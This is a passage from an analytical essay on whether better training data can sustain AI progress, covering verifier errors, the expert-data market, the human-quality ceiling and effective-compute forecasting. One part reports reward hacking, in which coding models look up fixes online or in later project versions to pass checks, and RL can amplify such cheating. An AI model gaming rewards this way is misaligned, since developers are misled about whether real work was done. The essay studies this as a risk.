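If *J* is positive, checking mistakes only slow learning down. If it is zero, the rewards carry no information, and if it is negative, the model learns to be wrong. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reports that experiments on programming tasks reproduced this switch at *J* = 0.

This makes RL look very tolerant of verifier errors. Suppose that 5% of 64 attempts are right, and that the verifier passes every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones. About 3.2 right and 3.0 wrong answers pass, so nearly half of the passing attempts are wrong. Yet *J* is 0.95, and RL still works well because most wrong answers fail. A developer who trained on the passing attempts as ordinary text would get much worse data.

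That tolerance depends on the mistakes being random. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which studies random errors in coding tests, warns that its controlled experiments don't cover persistent blind spots. If one trick always passes, the model earns the full reward every time it uses it. Exploiting such a flaw is called reward hacking. In coding tasks, Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that search for the solution online or look up a later version of the project that contains the fix.

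RL can make a rare way of cheating common. In the simplified model that Cheng and colleagues analyse, RL preserves the ratio between strategies that earn equal rewards, so an AI that starts out solving a task honestly 5% of the time and cheating 1% of the time ends up solving it honestly about 83% of the time and cheating 17%. Interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said that it takes many rounds of checking. This checking adds to the cost of every good environment, and the low price of cheaply generated ones doesn't reflect their risk of reward hacking.

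### Skills without a cheap check

For many valuable skills, no program can recognise a good answer. Unit tests show whether code works but not whether another engineer could maintain it, and nothing comparable exists for an essay or a research plan. Developers often have a second model grade answers against a list of criteria, which experts may have written. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) points out that the judge's competence limits such rewards. A judge that can't distinguish a good proof strategy from a merely plausible one will reward both, and the model will learn to sound plausible. Harder tasks can't fix this, so RL probably can't improve models as much in these areas as in mathematics or code.

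### A one-off gain from each environment

The gain from each environment is therefore one-off. The model learns what it can from the environment, its pass rate climbs, and further training then adds almost nothing. Adjustable difficulty delays this, but only for skills whose tasks can be made steadily harder, such as sorting ever longer lists.

Companies can keep building new environments, but they would have to build more each year to keep the gains constant. If every doubling of the number of environments gives the same improvement, which is a rough reading of the flattening curves, a company with 2,000 must add 2,000 this year, 4,000 next year and 8,000 the year after. At $20,000 each, hand-made environments would cost $40 million in the first year and about $1.3 billion in the sixth. Large companies could afford that for several years, if they could also solve quality control. Models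 could build the same number for a few thousand dollars, but nobody has shown that training on them still improves a frontier model much.

The resulting gains are also hard to express as a compute multiplier. Khatri and colleagues' curve has a ceiling for each set of tasks, and new tasks can raise it. A forecaster can estimate how much less compute it takes to reach a score below the old ceiling with the new tasks. But no amount of compute on the old tasks would reach a score above that ceiling, so the multiplier there has no finite value.

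I expect new environments to keep improving models for at least a few more years in coding, mathematics and computer use, where checks are easy to run and models can help build the tasks. Whether the improvement is steady depends on how fast the number of good environments grows, and there is little public evidence on that.

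## Is data bought from human experts a continuing source of gains?

AI companies pay lawyers, doctors and other specialists for examples and judgements on tasks where no program can check the result, such as writing a legal opinion or a treatment plan. Those who see better data as a continuing source of gains hold that this market can keep supplying it for as long as companies are willing to pay.

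### What companies buy

Suppose a company hires a tax adviser to make its model better at handling inheritance tax. The simplest thing it can buy is a worked solution, in which the adviser answers a client's question step by step. The company then trains the model to predict the adviser's text token by token, as in pretraining. It can also buy a recorded demonstration, which is a log of what the adviser did on a computer, such as which form they opened and what they typed in each box. The model learns from the log to predict the next action.

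Preference judgements take less of the adviser's time. The model writes two answers and the adviser picks the better one. A common training method, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), then compares the model with a frozen copy from before this stage and minimises

$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here *y*<sub>w</sub> is the preferred answer and *y*<sub>l</sub> the rejected one. π is the probability that the model gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability under the frozen copy. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how far the model can drift from the copy. At the start both ratios of π to π₀ are 1, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If β is 0.1, the loss falls to 0.31 once the preferred answer is 150 times as likely as before and the rejected one is 1/150 as likely.

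A rubric is a marking scheme. The adviser might award three points for applying the right exemption and two for noticing a deadline, and deduct four for inventing a rule. In RL, a second model marks each attempt against the rubric, and the mark is the reward.

Test questions usually stay out of training because training on them would make the test unreliable. The company uses the test to find the model's weak points, then buys data to improve them.

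Careful expert work is expensive even in small amounts. OpenAI's GDPval is a set of realistic work tasks from 44 occupations. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) estimates that it cost about $566,000 to make, or about $430 a task, assuming 30 tasks per occupation, five reviews of each task, 109 minutes per review and ordinary wages. The paper's own model-written alternative covers 43 occupations for less than $1,000, or under 50 cents a question, but the paper acknowledges that GDPval may still be the better test because its data are so good.

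### The size of the market

Mercor, which recruits specialists and sells their work to AI companies, took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). About 91% came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. Mercor's revenue in June was equivalent to $2 billion a year, about double the pace in January.

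The reported 70% growth is hard to reconcile with the same account's statement that Mercor's $614 million in revenue for the first half of 2026 exceeds its revenue for all of 2025. A 70% rise would mean revenue was $361 million in the first half of 2025 and less than $253 million in the second. Revenue would then have fallen sharply before more than doubling. The 70% may instead compare the first half of 2026 with all of 2025, in which case Mercor is growing at least 3.4x a year.

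Other sellers' figures are older or vaguer. Surge AI's figure of more than $1 billion is for 2025, and the only figure for Scale AI is Anson Ho's guess of a similar sum. Scale AI's business has since changed. Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion, and Scale AI's latest confirmed valuation of $29 billion is based on that deal, according to Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) describes a turn towards ordinary businesses as customers. *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Scale AI cut dozens of jobs from the team that serves leading AI labs, though the company says it is still investing in that work.

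These cuts don't show that labs want less expert data, because Meta's competitors have an obvious reason to buy from companies other than Scale AI. Some of Mercor's growth may be business that Scale AI lost, so the growth of one successful seller probably overstates the growth of the market.

The table sets data revenue beside spending on compute.

| Company | What the figure covers | Period | Amount |
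|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | Revenue from makers of foundation models | First half of 2026 | $0.56 billion |
| Surge AI | All revenue | 2025 | More than $1 billion |
| Anthropic | Compute and infrastructure expense | First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion |
| OpenAI | Payments to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier | 2025 | Nearly $17 billion |

The Anthropic figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the OpenAI figure from a second-hand account in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Mercor's sales to all foundation-model makers in those six months equaled about 6% of Anthropic's compute bill alone. That bill presumably includes the cost of serving customers, so data would be a larger share of the training budget.

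In 2025, the researcher Beren Millidge guessed that spending on data was growing about as fast as spending on compute, at 3–4x a year. Anthropic's compute expense grew 3.8x between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Mercor kept up only if the higher estimate of its growth is right. Compute budgets also have a lot of room to grow, since Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute (Forlini, 2026).

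Data sellers' revenue understates what AI companies spend on expert data because it excludes the salaries of employees who produce data in-house. Stan (2026), in *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit*, reports that Meta required some of its best engineers to label data.

### How far a billion dollars goes

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on expert writing, pays $100 an hour, and gets 1,000 finished tokens, or roughly 750 words, from each hour. It would get 10 billion tokens from 10 million hours of work, less than 0.3% of the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM. If the seller keeps a third of the money, as Mercor does, the company would get only 6.7 billion.

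At these rates an expert token costs 10 cents. Training a model with 300 billion active parameters on one token takes about 1.8 × 10¹² FLOP. If a GPU rents for $2.60 an hour and does 10¹⁸ useful operations per hour, training on one token costs about 0.0005 cents. The company could train on roughly 20,000 web tokens for the price of one expert token.

Bought data can therefore matter only through density, targeting or reuse. Density means that a model learns more from each token than from a token of web text. At these prices, density alone can't be enough, because even if expert text were 100 times as instructive per token as DCLM text, 10 billion tokens of it would be equivalent to only about a quarter of DCLM.

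Buying data for specific skills looks more promising. The web covers many professional skills badly. If careful worked examples in some occupation made up one millionth of DCLM, the corpus would contain 3.8 million tokens of them. A billion dollars spread evenly over 800 occupations would buy 12.5 million tokens for each, more than three times as much. This would hardly change the model's general ability to predict text, but it could change what the model can do in each occupation.

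Reuse makes the biggest difference to how much training data the company gets for its money. Suppose it spends $1 billion on practice tasks with rubrics instead of finished text. At $1,000 each, which is within the usual price range for RL tasks, it gets a million tasks. If the model makes 64 attempts at each and an attempt takes 100,000 tokens, one training run produces 6.4 trillion tokens of graded work, 1.7 times the size of DCLM, and the model writes almost all of it. The company also has to pay for the compute to generate the attempts, and the gain depends on how well the grader applies the experts' criteria.

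### What a bought example is worth

Few public experiments seem to measure the value of expert text. The closest is *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), which compares human and synthetic preference data at equal cost. The team trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. They priced a human judgement at $1.30, based on crowdworkers' earnings in an earlier project. A synthetic example, written by a small model and judged by a larger one, cost one to two cents. They scored each trained model by how often a judge model preferred its answers to reference answers.

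Synthetic data improved the models more than human data at every budget up to $1,000, but most of its benefit came from the first few hundred dollars, and adding more then had no effect or made the models worse. Human data helped little at those budgets, since $1,000 buys only 769 examples. At $13,000, or 10,000 examples, human data beat the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never matched synthetic data on summarisation.

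The helpfulness result gives some support to buying human data. For those two models, 10,000 human examples did better than any amount of synthetic data tested, including about 98,000 synthetic examples at the $1,000 budget. Banerjee and colleagues think the quality of the synthetic data limited how much it could improve the models, so human data may be worth buying to get past that limit, even when it is a poor way to get the first gains.

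Human data can also make models worse. One dataset inferred people's preferences from Reddit scores, and training on it made every model less helpful. On summarisation, an Alibaba model that started with a 41% win rate fell to 20% after 230 human examples and needed about 6,000 to recover. It reached 52% at 10,000 examples and 53% at 12,000. At a fixed budget of $13,000, mixtures of the two sources nearly always did worse than the better source alone.

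The experiment is stronger evidence about crowdwork than about expert data. A tax specialist costs far more than $1.30 per judgement and has knowledge that an 8-billion-parameter generator lacks. The answers were also scored by a model, which can't reward expertise it fails to recognise. The model agreed with two of the paper's authors about as often as they agreed with each other, but they were comparing everyday answers, so this doesn't test whether it could judge specialist work.

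More specialised data has produced larger effects from fewer examples. Training on 363 office tasks from Surge AI raised a model's score on difficult software tasks by almost six points. At $1,000 each, those tasks would cost $363,000.

### Why revenue does not measure the gain

Sellers' revenue measures demand for data, not the efficiency that companies gain from it. A simple comparison shows how weak a guide it is. Suppose a company spends *C* on compute and *D* on data, and the data gives a compute multiplier of *M*. It could instead have spent everything on compute. Buying the data is the better choice if

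$$M \cdot C > C + D, \quad\text{or}\quad M > 1 + \frac{D}{C}$$

If data costs 6% as much as compute, a multiplier of just over 1.06 is enough to justify the purchase. A company that expected its yearly purchases to add 7% to effective compute would buy them, and so would a company that expected them to triple it. By comparison, better web text gave about 51% a year between 2019 and 2025 in the retraining experiment. The spending is therefore compatible with a recurring gain far too small to sustain past software progress. (The comparison leaves out data that companies buy for skills that extra compute alone would never produce.)

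Valuations are an even less direct measure of the gains from expert data, because they depend on what investors expect. Mercor raised $750 million at a $20 billion valuation in November 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*), though part of the money went to buying employees' shares. Snorkel AI raised $350 million at a $3.5 billion valuation in September (Deutscher, 2026, *Training data provider Snorkel AI raises $350M at $3.5B valuation*). *Why China’s Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* (Osawa) describes a Chinese company that reached that valuation with only $30 million in orders.

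To measure the gain directly, a company would have to train with and without each purchase. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes doing this with small stand-in models and pricing the data by the result. It uses the Shapley value to share credit between purchases that overlap. For example, two sets of chemistry solutions might each raise a score by 4 points alone but by only 5 together. Removing either set would then cost 1 point, so judging each by its removal would credit them with only 2 points in total. The Shapley value instead averages what each set adds over every possible order of purchase, which gives each 2.5 points, for the full 5. For forecasting, though, the relevant figure is the 1 point the second set added after the first.

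### New fields and repeat purchases

The argument for continuing gains is that many fields remain to be covered. Foody (2026), in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, counts more than 800 occupations in the United States, each with tasks on which nobody has yet evaluated models. Foody, who runs Mercor, expects demand for specialised knowledge to compound as models improve, and says the company has a network of more than five million experts. Foody has a commercial interest in this forecast, but the basic point is plausible. A senior auditor's judgement is of little use to a model that can do only simple bookkeeping, but a better model might learn a lot from it.

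However, large budgets would cover 800 occupations quickly. Spending the billion dollars from the earlier calculation in one year pays for 12,500 hours of work on each occupation, or about six years of full-time work for one person. The second billion would have to go to narrower specialities, rarer cases or better experts. Companies also presumably start with the occupations that matter most to customers, such as programming, so later fields would add less to overall ability even if the training worked just as well.

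Some data has to be bought repeatedly because tax rules change every year and software companies redesign their products. These purchases only keep the model as useful as it was before the changes, so the spending continues without increasing the compute multiplier.

New customers can also raise data sellers' revenue without improving the best models. For example, a developer that buys the kind of data the leading developers bought two years earlier improves its own models but not the best model in the world. Mercor expects makers of foundation models to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030, because it plans to sell more to start-ups and large businesses. It also plans an office in Asia to attract customers that include Chinese model developers, according to Osawa in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

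Expert knowledge is finite too. As models improve, fewer people can correct them, so each useful hour of expert work costs more. A billion dollars buys 10 million hours at $100 an hour, but only 2 million at $500. Eventually a model may match the best people in a field, and it would then gain little from imitating their work.

Millidge compares the expert-data industry to the expert systems of the 1980s. Companies then paid specialists to explain their reasoning and programmers to turn it into rules, such as "if the patient has symptoms A and B, suspect disease C". Those programs could be useful in a narrow field but failed on cases outside their rules, and each new field needed a new set of rules. Today's specialists instead supply examples that models learn to imitate. Millidge thinks the need for so much hand-made data suggests that models still lack something essential about how to learn,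 and doubts that covering human skills one at a time would lead to superintelligence.

The comparison with expert systems holds for the cost of adding fields, but it probably understates how much learning carries over from one field to another. A rule for diagnosing infections doesn't help repair software, whereas the model that trained on office tasks got better at programming. Measuring the expert hours needed to bring a model to a given standard in each new field would show how far the comparison holds. If the hours stay constant, as they did with expert systems, companies can keep buying gains, but each gain will be confined to its own field and its cost won't fall. If the hours drop from one field to the next, the model is learning something general, and companies will need to buy much less expert data.

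## What happens to data quality once models outperform the people they learn from?

Forethought's September 2026 analysis concerns what happens to AI progress once models have little left to gain from imitating experts.

### The human-quality ceiling

Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the quality of the best data that developers can easily get from human experts or from things people have built. Demonstrations by a skilled undergraduate are below it. A practice task in which a model must rebuild a complex commercial program is close to it, because expert programmers wrote the original.

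According to Forethought, developers' past improvements have only moved training data closer to the limit of existing human skill. Filters remove text far below that limit, rewriting produces more text near it, and work bought from experts comes closer still. For example, OpenAI reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Forethought expects progress to slow when models reach the limit, because there is no existing skill above it to collect and constructing better examples is harder.

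Progress shouldn't stop, because developers can still use tasks whose answers are easier to check than to find. If a model practises writing a program to run as fast as possible until its version beats every human-written one, that version is training data better than any human example. Forethought notes that experts already build tasks they couldn't solve themselves.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

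Forethought considers whether data could fall short in quantity, quality or coverage during three periods. In the first, AI companies automate their own research; in the second, AI systems rapidly improve AI with roughly constant compute; and in the third, those systems learn jobs across the economy.

| Period | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies automate AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs | Companies may need practice data for most parts of research work |
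| AI systems do the research | No serious shortage | Harder to improve above the ceiling | New techniques have no human writing about them |
| AI systems learn other jobs | – | – | Little data on most jobs at first, but better learning methods need little |

Data quantity is no longer a factor in the second period because software progress means reaching the same ability with less compute and less data, and because researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment.

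Forethought thinks companies could gather data quickly in the third period. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, AI systems would have more than 300 years of experience to learn from. A bigger obstacle is that firms may refuse to share data that gives them an advantage over competitors.

### Techniques nobody has written about

Models know today's machine learning well because people have written so much about it, including millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use the Transformer in different ways. If AI systems invent a successor to the Transformer, no such body of writing will exist. The practice tasks will also be out of date, because people built them around today's programming languages and ways of working. A model could therefore outperform human researchers at improving Transformers but fall behind them on a design it had invented itself.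 Forethought calls this loss of ability the paradigm tax.

Training the next model on a model's description of its own invention helps less than one might expect, because current models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes. A few papers may be enough to teach a human specialist, but a developer would have to generate a large and varied collection of tutorials, worked examples and programs for the model.

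The experiments on rewriting suggest that this is possible, since a small generator can turn one document into many useful forms. But those experiments used web pages, often on subjects the generator had already learned about. It is harder to write good tutorials about a design that nobody fully understands yet. One advantage in machine learning is that a model can run the code and see whether it works.

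A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field, which requires learning from few examples. The reader thinks AI research may therefore struggle to accelerate on its own until models learn about as efficiently as people do. In that case, the shortage of examples would delay the start of rapid progress, rather than just slow it once it had begun. Forethought expects AI systems to compensate through their speed, numbers and breadth of knowledge, but this is a guess about systems that don't exist yet.

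### Better examples from longer thinking

A model can sometimes produce better training data than it learned from even when no program can check its answers. It needs only to give better answers when it thinks for longer. Iterated distillation and amplification uses this difference in a loop:

1. The developer picks questions that the model often gets wrong when it answers immediately.
2. The model spends far more compute on each question. It might try many approaches, divide the question into parts and criticise its own drafts. This is amplification.
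3. The developer trains the model to give the resulting answers immediately. This is distillation.
4. The improved model repeats the process on harder questions, starting from a higher level.

Suppose a model answers a type of yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. The majority answer from 25 attempts is then right about 85% of the time. If training on those majority answers raises the model's accuracy on a single attempt to 85%, the majority answer from 25 new attempts will almost always be right.

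But if a misconception makes the model right only 40% of the time, the majority answer is right only about 15% of the time, so training on it makes the model worse. Thinking for longer can therefore reinforce systematic mistakes even while it removes random ones.

Board games avoid this problem. AlphaZero searched through possible continuations to improve on its first guess at a move, then trained its network to predict the result of the search. The rules determined who won each game, so misjudging positions eventually led to lost games. This kind of training is least reliable in fields without such a test, where developers also depend most on experts.

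### Would the slowdown happen only once?

Forethought gives the example of AI systems that, without any data problem, would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If data problems made both steps take 50% longer, the steps would take six months and one and a half months. The second step would still be four times as fast as the first, so data problems would delay superintelligence without reducing the acceleration.

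This depends on the handicap staying about the same size. In the example, the handicap would have to grow fourfold, from 1.5 to 6, for the second step to take as long as the first. If the second step would otherwise have been only 20% shorter, a 25% increase would be enough to stop the acceleration.

Forethought expects a constant handicap because neither step can draw on human data. This is a good argument about the loss of human help, but it doesn't show that constructing data will keep taking the same amount of work. Harder tasks may need longer checks and more thinking for each useful example, which would raise the handicap at every step.

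The handicap could also shrink. If data gets gradually harder to improve as it approaches the ceiling, that difficulty has already slowed past progress, and passing the ceiling could make later steps easier than the trend suggests. Forethought considers this possibility but leans towards a sudden change, because collecting existing skill and constructing new skill seem quite different. Overall, it would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the period.

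### Can AI systems do the data research?

AI might also find better data faster than people have. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that many past improvements in pretraining data look like work that automated researchers could do by changing the data, training a model, testing it and keeping whatever helps. If so, the kind of progress that Patel and Han measured from 2019 to 2025 could speed up a lot once AI systems do the research.

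Testing changes to training data takes little compute only if results from small models predict what will help large ones. Ai2, the Allen Institute for AI, tested this with models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Comparing two corpora using models of a single small size, such as 150 million parameters, identified the better corpus for the largest models about 80% of the time. Suppose an automated researcher tests 100 changes, half of them helpful and half harmful by the same amount. With 80% accuracy it would accept 40 good changes and 10 bad ones, for a net gain 60% as large as perfect tests would give. Some errors will also be systematic, because strict filters do better in small runs and their advantage shrinks at larger scale.

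In 2026 several teams tried to automate data curation. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models write 1,200 programs to select pages from a 400-billion-token collection that Nvidia had already curated. Testing one program took four ten-minute runs, each on one GPU. At $2.60 per GPU-hour, 200 tests would cost about $350, not counting fees for the models that wrote the programs.

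The best programs beat DCLM's quality classifier and other human-designed methods, but all of those methods had higher loss than picking pages at random from the same collection. The best programs cut loss by at most 0.2% compared with random selection, and at 1.3 billion parameters random selection did slightly better. The test text came from the same collection, which favours random selection. On a set of 22 tasks, the best program scored 0.273 at 1.3 billion parameters and random selection scored 0.261, a difference about as large as the variation between runs. This could mean that little was left to gain from selection, or that the search was too limited to find it.

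Less carefully curated data leaves more room for improvement. In *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, Kang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to choose 10,000 of 665,000 examples for training a model that answers questions about images. Random choices averaged a score of 31.9, and the best published method averaged 33.3. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7 after ten attempts. Average results kept improving up to 50 attempts. The agents mostly made small adjustments to ideas that had already worked, such as the mix of sources. When the researchers required each attempt to adapt a published method, an agent found a selection rule that beat published ones using a tenth as much data.

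Agents have also improved training for mathematics. In *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs*, Ding, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained on examples chosen by an agent solved 14 of 30 problems (47%) from a 2025 school competition at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 10 (33%) when the examples were chosen at random. Across four held-out tests, the average success rate of a single attempt rose less, from 43.6% to 45.3%. The agents' scores kept rising on the problems that guided their search, but these later gains did not always carry over to the held-out problems.

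Writing new data is less reliable. In *RSIBench-Data*, Meng, Du and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 16 hours and $500 of training to improve a 35-billion-parameter model on each of six benchmarks. In 14 of the 24 cases, a later attempt beat the first. Of the searches that continued after their best attempt, 78% ended with a worse one. A developer can keep the best version, so the extra attempts waste compute but don't leave the developer with a worse model. Claude Opus 4.8 generated the worked examples in all cases, so part of the gain was distillation from a stronger model.

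These results affect the two halves of Greenblatt's argument differently. Automation could make data selection much faster, but the gains from filtering would then also end sooner. For gains from better data to continue, AI systems would have to get good at constructing data.

*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents write practice tasks. It gave five agents 24 existing tasks and records of DeepSeek V4 Pro's attempts at each, then asked them to write new tasks that would be useful for training that model. For a task to count, the model had to solve it between one and four times in six attempts. Only 15% to 25% of the agents' tasks met this condition, and no agent scored above 20 out of 100 overall.

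DeepSeek's model met the difficulty condition most often when it wrote tasks for itself. But 7 of its 12 tasks of the right difficulty failed other checks, apparently in large part because they stayed too close to the originals. The best agent produced roughly one acceptable task in five. Developers might tolerate that rate if attempts are cheap, since they can discard the rest. However, these agents started from human-made tasks and weren't trying to write tasks beyond the ability of human experts.

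AI systems still need people to direct much of their research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes from early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval that it cannot.

### Different ceilings in different fields

Models can outperform experts in one part of a field, such as writing fast programs, while still learning from them in another, such as keeping those programs easy to maintain. Training data can also go beyond what experts have produced. If a model finds a proof that no mathematician has found, a proof checker can confirm it and developers can train on it.

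Some critics expect the difficult parts to delay progress more than Forethought does. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the news outlet Transformer, includes the views of Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Reed thinks AI research depends on skills that people have never fully recorded, such as choosing promising ideas and coordinating dozens of projects. He expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work, collecting the data and learning to use it would take many months. Such delays could lengthen an AI takeoff by several years.

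Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice environments, told Transformer that expert knowledge already limits how many it can make. One project needs people skilled at attacking AI systems, and "only so many" top specialists exist. McIntyre's company benefits if buyers believe that expertise is scarce, but his claim fits other evidence that quality control limits how many good tasks developers can buy. In fields with few top specialists, data may become hard to improve long before models pass the best human experts, because few people are near that level.

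If progress slowed greatly once models outperformed the people they learn from, the slowdown should appear first in mathematics and coding, where models are strong and have used a lot of expert-level data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found no such slowdown at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's models have been improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace, and that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. The estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

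This counts against a large slowdown in fields with clear answers, but it can't rule out a small one. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, which could have made up for data that was becoming harder to improve. Outsiders can't check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

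Pretraining gives weaker evidence. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes a chart showing that the loss of Anthropic's pretrained models falls over time, as OpenAI's does. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on the RL that follows, so it can't show whether models are learning from checked solutions that no person could have written.

A better test would track progress in fields such as law and medicine, where models may come to match specialists while developers still lack easy ways to check the models' answers. If progress in those fields slowed as models neared specialist level but continued in mathematics and coding, the cause would more likely be the difficulty of constructing training data than a general slowdown in AI research.

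## How should data gains enter a forecast of effective compute?

Forecasters can't wait to see whether progress in law and medicine slows before they choose a number for data. Most of them choose one without meaning to, because they extrapolate software progress as a whole and better data is part of it. The effect of that choice is easier to see if we split effective compute into three parts:

$$\ln E = \ln C + \ln A + \ln D$$

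Effective compute *E* is the product of training compute *C*, a multiplier *A* for better model designs and training methods, and a multiplier *D* for better data. Both multipliers start at 1 on some reference date. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so a forecaster can add yearly logarithmic growth rates. If compute grows 5x a year, designs and methods improve 1.24x and data improves 1.51x, effective compute grows about 9.4x a year.

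Adding the logarithms of the gains from designs and data gives the exact total only if the gains multiply. In the retraining experiment they didn't, and multiplying them gave a total three times too large after six years. A forecaster who starts from separately measured gains should therefore subtract an overlap term, which had reached about ln 3, or 1.1, by the end of the experiment.

### Four forms for the data term

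The simplest form is constant growth:

$$\ln D = g\,t$$

Data then multiplies effective compute by the same factor every year. At 1.51x a year, *g* is 0.41. Anyone who extends past software progress at a constant growth rate uses this form, whether or not they mention data.

If the gains come from a finite stock, such as the good pages in a web crawl, a saturating term fits better:

$$\ln D = K\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

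*K* is the logarithm of the largest multiplier the stock can give, and τ sets how quickly developers collect it. They collect 63% of *K* in τ years and 86% in 2τ. The growth rate starts at *K*/τ a year and falls towards zero.

Some gains depend on the size of the training run, not on the date. For a filter that stops helping at some amount of compute *C*\*, a simple form is

$$\ln D = m\,\ln\frac{C^*}{C} \quad \text{for } C < C^*$$

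and zero beyond that point. The earlier example, a filter that gives 10x at 10²⁵ FLOP and nothing at 10³⁰, has *m* = 0.2, so ln *C* + ln *D* grows only 0.8 times as fast as ln *C*. The date doesn't appear in the formula, so the filter's advantage lasts longer if compute grows more slowly.

The view that data gains recur corresponds to a sum of saturating terms, one for each new source:

$$\ln D = \sum_i K_i\left(1 - e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau_i}\right)$$

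Filtering, rewriting, and practice tasks in some new field could each be a separate term in a sum. Source *i* contributes nothing until it becomes available at time *t*ᵢ. The sum can keep rising even though each term levels off.

Whether *D* rises steadily depends on the size of the sources and the gaps between them. If a source with the same *K* arrives every Δ years, ln *D* grows by *K*/Δ a year on average. To sustain growth of 1.51x a year, each source must multiply *D* by about 2.3 in total if sources arrive every two years, or by 5.2 if they arrive every four. If sources that multiply *D* by 2.3 arrive only every four years, growth averages 1.23x a year.

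Data gains can also level off even if new sources keep arriving forever. If the first source is worth 2.3x and each later one has half the logarithmic gain of the one before, their combined gain never exceeds about 5.3x.

If new sources of data gains stopped arriving, a forecaster might not notice for some time. Suppose 2.3x sources have been arriving every two years for a long time, each with τ = 2. The yearly growth rate swings between about 1.9x just after an arrival and 1.3x just before the next, and averages 1.51x. If no further source arrives, growth follows its usual pattern for two years after the last one. In the third year, it falls to 1.2x instead of jumping back up.

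### A forecast to 2030

If data keeps improving at 1.51x a year from 2025 to 2030, it will multiply effective compute by 7.9. If only a 2x gain is left, effective compute in 2030 will be 3.9x lower than that forecast. The 2x figure is roughly the middle of the 1.1x to 5x range guessed earlier for filtering English web text.

The shortfall is much larger if total software progress is faster than the retraining experiment measured. In that experiment, data's separate gain was 0.41 a year on a logarithmic scale and the model recipe's was 0.22, so data made up about 66% of the sum. The table applies the same share to software progress of 3x a year, which is near the low end of published estimates, and to Ho's best guess of 10x a year. It also converts each shortfall into the time training compute growth would need to make it up. Epoch AI's estimate of 5x a year is for growth since 2020, and 2.9x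 is the rate to expect once training runs stop getting longer.

| Software progress | Data's part | Data gain over five years | Shortfall if only 2x is left | Time to make it up at 5x compute a year | At 2.9x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9x a year | 1.5x a year | 7.9x | 3.9x | 10 months | 15 months |
| 3x a year | 2.1x a year | 37x | 18x | 22 months | 33 months |
| 10x a year | 4.5x a year | 1,930x | 960x | 51 months | 77 months |

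A forecast date would slip by less than this, because model designs would presumably keep improving after data stalled. If designs keep contributing their share of the growth and compute grows 5x a year, a milestone expected in 2030 would arrive 9, 18 or 34 months later in the three cases.

Overlap affects the rows differently. The total in the first row multiplies the separate gains, so it is too high even if data gains never stall. Patel and Han's combined estimate of 1.57x a year gives 2.4x less effective compute by 2030 than 1.9x a year does. Estimates like 3x and 10x come from comparing finished models, so they already include any overlap, but data's share of them is uncertain. In the retraining experiment, data accounted for between half and 90% of the combined gain, depending on which change comes first. At 10x a year, those shares imply a shortfall of between 160x and 16,000x in 2030.

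### Why past data cannot reveal the ceiling

Fitting the saturating curve to the record can't determine *K*, because very different curves pass through the same points. The table shows constant growth and three saturating curves, each of which reaches the measured 12x after six years.

| Curve | Gain after three years | Gain after six years | Further gain in the next five years | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
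| Constant growth | 3.5x | 12x | 7.9x | None |
| Saturating, τ = 12 years | 4.0x | 12x | 3.7x | 550x |
| Saturating, τ = 6 years | 4.7x | 12x | 2.3x | 51x |
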